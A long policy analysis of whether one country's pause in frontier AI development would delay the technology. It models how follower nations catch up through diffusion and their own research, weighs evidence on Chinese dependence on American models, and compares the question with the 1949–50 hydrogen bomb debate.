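For the cryptography findings, a delay would give organisations time to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If nobody else finds or steals the attacks before then, those systems should be safe from them. Replacing encryption across the internet will take years, so organisations that move slowly would get much less protection from the same delay.

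### What can be hidden

A model's weights are the easiest ingredient to hide, because a company can sell the model's answers without handing over the file. A company can also hide an entire model for a while. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and the private talks about cryptography stayed secret for months. But a company can't sell a model that it keeps completely hidden, and it needs sales to pay for the next one. The Manhattan Project never had this problem because the government paid for it.

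General methods are much harder to keep secret than the exact recipe for a particular model.

Success may be the hardest thing to hide, partly because people need to know about a danger to protect themselves from it. The NSA could not tell everyone to replace their encryption without revealing that someone had found a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI then reassured the public that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. Rivals also learned from this that AI had found flaws in the older cryptography and that it was worth searching there.

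## Would followers keep advancing if the leader stopped?

A follower six months behind might be almost ready to lead, or it might be copying nearly everything it has. While the leader keeps moving, both have the same lag. The difference appears only when the leader stops and there is nothing new to copy.

No leading country has stopped advancing in AI, so estimates rest on judgement and modelling. In *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American AI models and methods. In November, Gan built a mathematical model around these two guesses.

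### Catch-up time

Gan treats capability as a single number. The follower trails the leader by a gap G. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a to its capability, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap, so the follower's speed is a + δG.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap at the halt is G₀, then after t months it is

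G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The catch-up time is therefore

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

The leader's lead in months is easier to find. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀, so the gap was worth

lead = G₀ / (a + δG₀)

Gan calls this the raw lead, and it equals the follower's lag. Dividing T by it leaves an expression that depends only on u = δG₀/a, the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research:

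T / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

### A six-month lead

Suppose the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, so the ratio is 2. Then u is about 3.9, and diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress.

The table shows this case month by month. One unit of capability is what the leader used to gain in a month, so the follower starts at a speed of 1, with a = 0.20 and δ = 0.133.

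| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share of speed from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

After the leader stops, the follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. If the leader had continued, the follower would have reached the leader's stopping point in six months, because it would have had newer work to copy. Once it catches up, the follower advances the frontier at only a fifth of the leader's old pace.

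The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the length of the lead. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight. After catching up, the follower would advance at 6 percent of the leader's old pace in the first case and 42 percent in the second. Gan derived all these shares from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up takes about a year, so they aren't evidence for that guess.

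### Followers that only research or only copy

If there is no diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lead. A follower six months behind takes six months to reach the point where the leader stopped, then keeps advancing at full speed. Anyone who says that China would catch up after only six months of a pause, because it is six months behind, is assuming no diffusion.

If the leader stops and the follower does no research of its own, the frontier stops advancing. The follower keeps catching up but never fully closes the gap, which halves about every five months at the diffusion rate in the example.

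Real followers are somewhere in between. Chinese companies clearly do their own research, so the frontier would eventually move again, but how soon and how fast depend on a.

### A leader that slows instead of stopping

If the leader slows to speed ν, the gap G changes at a rate of ν − a − δG and settles towards (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but it eventually overtakes a slower leader unless that leader finishes what it is building first.

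In the six-month example, the leader keeps its lead at any speed above a fifth of its old pace. If it slows to half speed, the gap settles at about 2.2 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower also slows to half speed because it has less to copy. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of twelve. If the leader instead slows to a tenth of its old pace, it loses the lead after about 16 months.

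### Growing compute

Gan's full model is set in a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, better models speed up research, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it.

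In this version, the follower starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which would require 1.7 percent of the leader's compute under the square-root rule.

This looks too low for China, which has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Gan also tried followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research:

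| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

If the leader is six months ahead and research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would research about 0.32 times as fast and catch up in eight to nine months. That seems a better central estimate than twelve months. But the square-root rule is an assumption, and a country's compute is split among many companies.

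In the full model, a leader can stay ahead by devoting a constant 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it devotes 0.5 percent, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

A leader that loses its lead may still regain it. In one simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it after 12. The follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader's compute keeps growing during the pause, so when it restarts it completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. Gan notes that a temporary lead could be valuable if the follower can use it before either side finishes.

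Growing compute would also shorten the time a follower needs to catch up after breaking a pause that both countries had agreed to. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need twelve months. If it waited a year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the capability gap would be the same. The leader would therefore need to detect cheating sooner as the pause went on. With the costs and benefits Gan chose, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive for a voluntary agreement after month 18.9.

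A leader can also lengthen the time a follower takes to catch up. Halving the diffusion rate, perhaps through better security, extends it from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, extends it to 13.5 months.

### What the pause does to the risk

Gan also simulated the chance of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, during the takeoff period. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches the finish. It might end then if, for example, that country could use its AI to protect everyone from the other country's AI.

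| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if it lasts until both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Twelve-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |

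If the first arrival ends the danger, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk from 80 to 29 percent, mostly because of the safety research done during the pause. The pause reduces the risk far less if the leader gives all its compute to customers instead of safety research.

The risk ceiling and the rule about older models lead to more risk than a race, even though each makes the leader's own development safer. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with weaker safety. Under the ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 percentage points of the risk, up from 13 in the race.

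If the danger lasts until both countries finish, a one-sided pause hardly helps unless the follower becomes safer too. The 94 percent figure falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as a leader at full speed, and to 47 percent if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In these simulations, sharing safety research helps more than extending the lead.

Gan presents these inputs as a scenario and did not estimate them from data. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the 75 percent risk of catastrophe for a leader developing at full speed with no rival. If that risk is 25 percent instead, a race carries a risk of 28 percent. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the best one-sided pause reduces the risk from 87 to 49 percent. The ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages, but it also depends on when the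 danger ends.

### Evidence that followers depend on the leader

The 2026 essay *America First* makes the most direct case that followers get much of their progress from the leader. It argues that if Chinese progress tracks American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone's without the need for a treaty. But the essay calls this argument speculation and describes its evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also acknowledges that American companies now rely on several techniques that Chinese companies invented.

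Epoch AI has a stronger argument, based on compute. A company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can try to make up for it by copying their methods, training on their models' outputs or inventing better methods, but only invention can take it past the frontier. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to be better at inventing methods, because most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments. Google developed the transformer and OpenAI developed reasoning models, and both companies have plenty of compute.

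Epoch AI asked whether a follower can overtake a leader that keeps going. If the leader stops, a shortage of compute slows the follower but doesn't stop it. So this is good evidence that a is small compared with the leader's speed, but no evidence that it is close to zero.

Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through distillation, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. It thinks closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. But this argument combines copying with access to chips, and that access would continue during a pause unless the government restricted it separately.

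*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that distillation improves a model's test scores more than its ability to recover from mistakes. Test scores may therefore understate how much followers depend on the leader. A company whose model matches the leader's on tests may be less ready to build the next model than its lag suggests.

scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will need roughly nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of the catch-up time. But it assumes that American companies keep releasing work to copy. If that work matters, catching up with a halted leader would take longer.

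### Evidence that they could continue alone

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disputes that Chinese progress would slow much without access to frontier models. It calls those models' outputs a very good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but not the main driver of progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects only a "temporary setback", which would be worst for independent companies, whereas large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

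Neither piece settles whether followers would keep advancing, because distillation is only one way AI methods spread. A follower cut off from American models could still read American papers, hire people and learn from new releases which approaches work. If the leader stopped research and releases altogether, followers would lose most of these sources too.

DeepSeek's inventions are better evidence of independent ability. It developed GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by compressing what a model has to remember about earlier text. Both help developers do more with scarce compute. But making AI more efficient is different from finding new directions for research, and followers have done much less of the latter in public. MiniMax's code-breaking M4 model may be an early exception.

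Followers can also learn from one another. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers in place of Claude or GPT. After an American halt, Chinese companies could keep combining their discoveries as long as they kept publishing. Gan's model leaves out this exchange because it treats the follower as a single developer.

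### Using the leader's last model to build the next one

A follower might be able to skip much of the leader's research by using the leader's AI. Suppose the leader uses its first model to develop a second, and the second to develop a third. A follower with access to the third model could use it to develop a fourth without doing the research behind the first three. If the leader stops at the third model but keeps selling access to it, its rival can still use that model for research.

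In Gan's equations, this help would increase a, the follower's own research speed. Ordinary diffusion fades as the gap closes, but an AI research assistant is just as useful after the follower has caught up. If the leader's last model doubled a in the six-month example, the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about eight. After catching up, the follower would advance the frontier at two fifths of the leader's old pace instead of one fifth.

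Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research, according to Anthropic.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found mixed evidence in August 2026 on how much AI currently speeds up AI research. Anthropic's measurements showed faster progress starting with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. IFP also cites a METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, so AI's help with research will probably matter more in a later pause than in one that started now.

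The follower also needs chips to run its AI researchers and test their ideas. In an earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated that increasing the supply of top research talent a thousandfold would speed up progress by a factor of only about 25, because compute would become the bottleneck. So a follower with a tenth of the developer's compute gets much less out of the same model.

The leader can limit this help by keeping its best model private, rationing access or refusing suspicious customers. These measures fail if someone steals the model's weights. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined government, so racing could give China the most advanced models soon after they are built. On that view, a leader that paused and used the time to improve its security might later have a larger lead.

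Automated research could also make a change of leader harder to reverse. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies in which diffusion narrows a lead while AI-driven research and reinvested profits widen it. In the model, once the feedback from research and profits is strong enough, even a modest lead keeps growing. If the model is right, stopping would be riskiest just before that feedback began, because a follower that caught up might benefit from it instead.

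### How fast Chinese compute could grow

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are rapidly catching up in the fast memory that AI chips need, and that Huawei's chips, though weaker than Nvidia's best, could close the gap in future. It adds that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run.

But Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Both accounts can be right, since Huawei can make more and better chips every year while Nvidia's output grows even faster.

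While the United States keeps advancing, China's ability to catch up depends on how much compute it has relative to the United States. If the United States stopped, any growth in Chinese compute would help China close the gap, even if American compute grew faster.

China could also put more of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, based on figures from 2024, gives China 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, with two thirds of them going to a single national effort. That project would have 10 percent of the world total, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the largest American project, or between half and two thirds as much. A follower with half the leader's compute is near the bottom of Gan's table, where the catch-up time is about six months and copying hardly matters. China's share of compute has since fallen further behind, and nothing suggests that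 it has concentrated its chips this much, though an American halt might give it a reason to do so.

If the leader stopped, followers might instead slow down. Chan says that Chinese policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, than in using AI throughout the economy. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which includes a long effort to catch up in chips. A country with this strategy might not want to pay for the expensive experiments a leader has to run. As with the British and French bombs, its pace would depend partly on what the government decided to pay for.

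The real diffusion share is probably between 40 and 80 percent. At that share, a follower five to nine months behind would catch up in roughly six to eighteen months, most likely in somewhat less than a year. It would then probably advance the frontier at well under half the leader's old pace, at least at first. These estimates are a judgement based on a simple model, and the follower could move much faster with a stolen AI model or a crash programme.

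### How to measure the dependence

*America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models' public capabilities. This would help predict what happens after a halt, but a company that copied might have eventually developed the same abilities on its own. The prediction also requires an estimate of how much longer that would have taken.

Researchers could estimate this by comparing the follower's monthly progress with the size of the gap. If the follower gained 1.0 units in a month when it was 6 units behind, and 0.6 when it was 3 behind, a straight line through those points would give δ = 0.133 and a = 0.2, the values in the six-month example. This is difficult in practice because the lag has been fairly steady for years, which leaves little variation to learn from, and the follower's compute has been growing at the same time.

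A sudden loss of access to the leader's models would be better evidence of whether followers would keep advancing if the leader stopped. American companies' new defences against distillation may cause such a loss, but it will not show how much of the follower's progress comes from papers, hiring and imitation.

The only complete test is for the leader to stop, and the result would take months to become clear. Three months after the stop, a follower that had been six months behind would still be 3.5 months behind if it had depended on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress, and 3 months behind if it had needed no help. Current benchmarks cannot reliably detect a half-month difference. The difference would be much clearer after six months, but by then a follower that needed no help would have caught up.

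## The argument that one nation's restraint cannot matter, premise by premise

People who oppose a one-sided slowdown often say it would be pointless, because someone else would build the same AI anyway. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Followers reach the leader's level within months.
2. They would keep advancing at nearly the same pace without the leader.
3. The restraining nation cannot close the routes of diffusion at a bearable cost.
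4. What matters is the date when anyone crosses a given level of capability.

They conclude that one nation's restraint moves that date by months at most, and so cannot matter. This last step also assumes that a few months are worth little, which people rarely state.

### Who argues this way, and who disagrees

Hardly anyone defends all four premises. American officials mostly argue that the country must not lose to China. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. If only the date matters, and not who gets there first, a nation loses nothing by letting a rival win. Hegseth is arguing that restraint would do harm, which contradicts the claim that it would have no effect.

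Anthropic makes a similar argument in its May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028. It says that the political system in which people first build the most capable AI will shape the rules for it, and that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures. But Anthropic also believes the United States could secure a lead of one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the premises that followers would advance just as fast on their own and that nobody can block the routes by which AI methods spread.

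Many people in the industry accept a version of this argument about companies. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies said that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to help build the tools for a joint slowdown. A day later the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei was among those who signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

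American AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month, so a company that stopped could lose its lead to a domestic rival within weeks. But a country that stopped all its companies would probably keep its lead for six months or more.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that followers would keep their pace if the leader slowed down. They argue that the leader's progress speeds up its competitors, so the faster America develops AI, the sooner China will have something comparable.

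Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that there is a race and does not defend a one-sided pause. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argues that the safety laws under discussion would add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. If America could train models ten times as big as China's without these laws, it could train models 9.8 times as big with them. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so by his figures the laws would shorten the lead by three to six days at most. Objections to a national halt are therefore not a reason to oppose rules this light.

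### How well the claims about followers hold up

The best Chinese models are probably five to nine months behind, so followers do reach the leader's current level within months. They would take somewhat longer to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

The weakest premise is that they would keep their pace. A follower that gets 40 to 80 percent of its progress from diffusion slows down as it catches up, which delays levels far above the leader's much more than levels just above it. Suppose the follower needs T months to catch up, and then advances at a fraction v of the leader's old pace. A level that the leader would have reached m months after the halt then arrives late by

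delay = T + m(1/v − 1)

The table applies this to a leader that is six months ahead and stops for good, using the simple version of Gan's model.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Delay to a level just above the leader's | Delay to a level the leader would have reached in 6 months | Delay to a level the leader would have reached in 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
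| 40% | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 60% | 9 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 36 months | 60 months |

The longest delay estimates are probably too high, because the follower's compute would grow and AI would speed up its research. Such delays would also require the leader to stay stopped for years after losing its lead, which few governments would accept. Still, "months at most" is a safe estimate only for the next level or so, or if the follower hardly depends on the leader.

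The premise about how AI spreads is about half right. A nation cannot keep general methods secret for long, but it can guard model weights and make distillation harder at a modest cost.

### Whether only the date matters

Some dangers depend heavily on when anyone, in any country, first reaches a certain level of AI capability. If developers cannot control systems above that level, the danger begins when someone builds the first one. But the harm also depends on how well prepared people are by then and on who builds it.

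With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The company has an interest in this argument, but defenders clearly gained from having the model before most attackers did. A nation would keep this kind of head start if it only restricted the release of its models, but not if it stopped building them.

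In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that being first gives a country a lasting advantage. He notes that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, and that they reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Anthropic expects the military to use new capabilities within weeks. Both could be right about different uses, since a hacking tool is useful as soon as it works, while a weapon system needs testing and trained crews.

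Being first would matter most if a small lead kept growing, as it can in RAND's model of automated research. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and limited supplies of chips and electricity would slow the leader. This may be the most important disagreement in the debate, and nobody has good evidence on it yet.

### What a few months are worth

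The value of a delay depends on the work people do during it, and in Gan's simulations of a pause, most of the benefit came from safety research. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, has listed what he would do with slower development. His list, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), includes better methods for understanding what goes on inside models, outside auditors with practical experience overseeing AI companies, stronger ways to control AI systems, and better defences against biological attacks. Much of this would take years, but auditors could do useful work in six months.

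The same few months could be worth more later. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects fully automated AI research to make as much progress each day as now takes three to six months. His estimate may be far too high. But if progress speeds up even tenfold, a one-month pause would hold back as much progress as a ten-month pause does today, and AI could do much of the safety research. A country that uses up its lead on an early pause may have no lead left by then.

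The risk of losing the lead counts against a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that six months of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 17 percent, but that the pause creates a 10 percent chance that the follower arrives first. If the risk is 20 percentage points higher when the follower is first, the pause adds 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, for a total of 19 percent, and is worth it. If the risk is 40 points higher, the total is 21 percent, so the pause makes catastrophe more likely. People who agree about how long a pause would last can still disagree about whether to have one.

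In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain more time to manage the risks. They treat months as valuable, which is inconsistent with the claim that a few months cannot matter.

### Whether restraint invites restraint

Restraint would achieve much more if it persuaded rivals to hold back too. Axios describes the position of AI companies and countries as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Graylin thinks a stag hunt is a better model for much of the competition. In that game, a player does best by holding back if the other does too. The numbers below are made up to show the difference, and a higher number is better for the player choosing.

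| Your choice | Stag hunt: rival holds back | Stag hunt: rival races | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In this stag hunt, if the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). So holding back is better when p is above two thirds, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is never better.

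The two games differ only in whether racing alone is better than having everyone hold back, and that depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. Irving has argued that frontier AI is now so dangerous that companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and that one company stopping makes it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz quotes this argument but was not yet convinced in August 2026 that a company should stop on its own.

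The Chinese government would match an American halt only if it shared this fear. If it saw AI mainly as a source of military power, it would use the halt to catch up. Graylin accepts that the prisoner's dilemma may describe the national security side better, but argues that the two countries play it repeatedly. A country can then start by cooperating and afterwards copy its rival's last move, provided each can see what the other is doing.

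### Restraint by a leader and by a follower

Only a leading country can delay the frontier directly, and if that country stops, followers also have nothing new to copy from it. If a country well behind stops, the leader carries on and the frontier advances almost as fast as before.

A follower's restraint can still help indirectly. A leader with no close rival can slow down for longer without losing its lead. If the follower is the main source of open-weight models, its restraint also delays the spread of capabilities that the leader already has.

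An argument that works for Britain or France may fail for the United States, and it would also fail for China if China took the lead.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

The United States has faced a decision about restraint before, over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some scientists and politicians wanted an urgent programme to build one. They called it the Super and expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

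Edward Teller was the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. In 1945 he told Enrico Fermi that nobody could prevent the weapon, only delay it by some years, according to Galison and Bernstein (1989). Opponents could reply that such a delay might be worthwhile.

The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), which Robert Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and all hoped the world could avoid it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They noted that existing instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

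The majority did not count on Soviet restraint. They argued that building the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too. If the Soviet Union used one, they wrote, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". They proposed giving up only this one weapon, and they wanted more and better atomic bombs.

McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, describes what happened next in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that an American decision to hold back "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere" and that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, they all nodded, and he said that in that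 case "we have no choice".

### What waiting would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975), a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, estimates what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and that the United States would then have started an urgent programme of its own. York thinks this programme would have produced a full hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, because the Americans would by then have had better computers and more experimental results.

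Without the American test of November 1952, which showed that a much better design existed, York thinks the Soviet programme would more likely have taken longer. In his worst plausible case, it would have moved as fast as it really did.

| | First American hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet hydrogen bomb test | Delay to the first such test by anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | – |
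| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | About 3 to 3½ years |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | About 3 years |

If Truman had not ordered the H-bomb crash program, the Soviet Union would, in the worst case, have tested a prototype about five months before the United States. Turning a prototype into a large stockpile usually takes years. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. By 1955 it had about 3,057 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about 200, according to *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012).

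### Objections to York's estimate

Wellerstein largely agrees with York but asks whether, without Truman's programme, the Americans would have found the working design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of in 1951. Hans Bethe, who wrote a secret history of the project in 1952, said the design came from "a series of accidents". Americans starting in 1953 might have been less lucky, and the Soviet Union could then have been the only country with the weapon for more than five months. But Soviet scientists needed a similar idea, and without the American test they would have had less reason to look for it.

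It is also unclear how much the Soviets learned from that test. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that its fallout may have given away the main secret, that the bomb squeezed its fuel to a very high density. A good physicist could have inferred this from the mix of heavy elements in the debris. Bethe told them that British scientists had learned the secret this way, from fallout of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had shared with them. According to Wellerstein, the Soviets later said they had bungled their own analysis. If so, York's worst case is somewhat more likely, though the Soviets still knew from the American test that a far bigger explosion was possible.

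The information about the hydrogen bomb that Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union was probably useless, because the design the Americans were pursuing in 1946 could not have worked. The Americans' later successful test was potentially a much better source of information than a spy.

Bundy calls York's case "persuasive technically, but not politically", because any president who held back and then saw an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage. This seems right, and it applies equally to a president who paused AI and then saw a Chinese company take the lead. York later worked for a ban on nuclear tests, so he may have been inclined to think restraint was safe, but his dates do not depend on his politics.

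The committee's hope of setting an example was the weakest part of its case. Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave solid reasons to expect the Soviet Union to follow. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it.

### Where the nuclear case supports the argument, and where it does not

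The Joint Chiefs were right that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme, which began at about the same time as the American one. York's worst case also fits the way the futility argument calculates delay. If the follower needs no help, the leader's restraint delays the technology by about the length of the follower's lag, which was three years for the hydrogen bomb and is only months for AI.

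But three years would have mattered, because Truman left office in January 1953 and Stalin died that March. York thought their successors, Eisenhower and Khrushchev, were more interested in limiting weapons and might have reached an agreement, although he put the chance at much less than even. An AI pause of six months would be much less likely to last until new leaders took over.

The United States could also have waited fairly safely. It had thousands of atomic bombs to fall back on, and it could detect a Soviet test within days. A country that pauses AI has weaker protection, because its older models may be unable to defend it against newer ones. A rival can train a model without anyone abroad noticing and run many copies as soon as it is finished. But a country that kept its chips and researchers could probably resume within months, while the United States in York's scenario needed at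 least two years.

Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the options he was given, but that his advisers left out the option of proposing a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Each side could have checked the other's compliance from outside its territory. Vannevar Bush urged something similar in 1952, shortly before the first American test, but by then the programme had too much momentum. A similar agreement on AI would need a way to check what a rival's chips are doing. Fist and colleagues say the technology for this is immature and that barely 50 people in the world are working on it.
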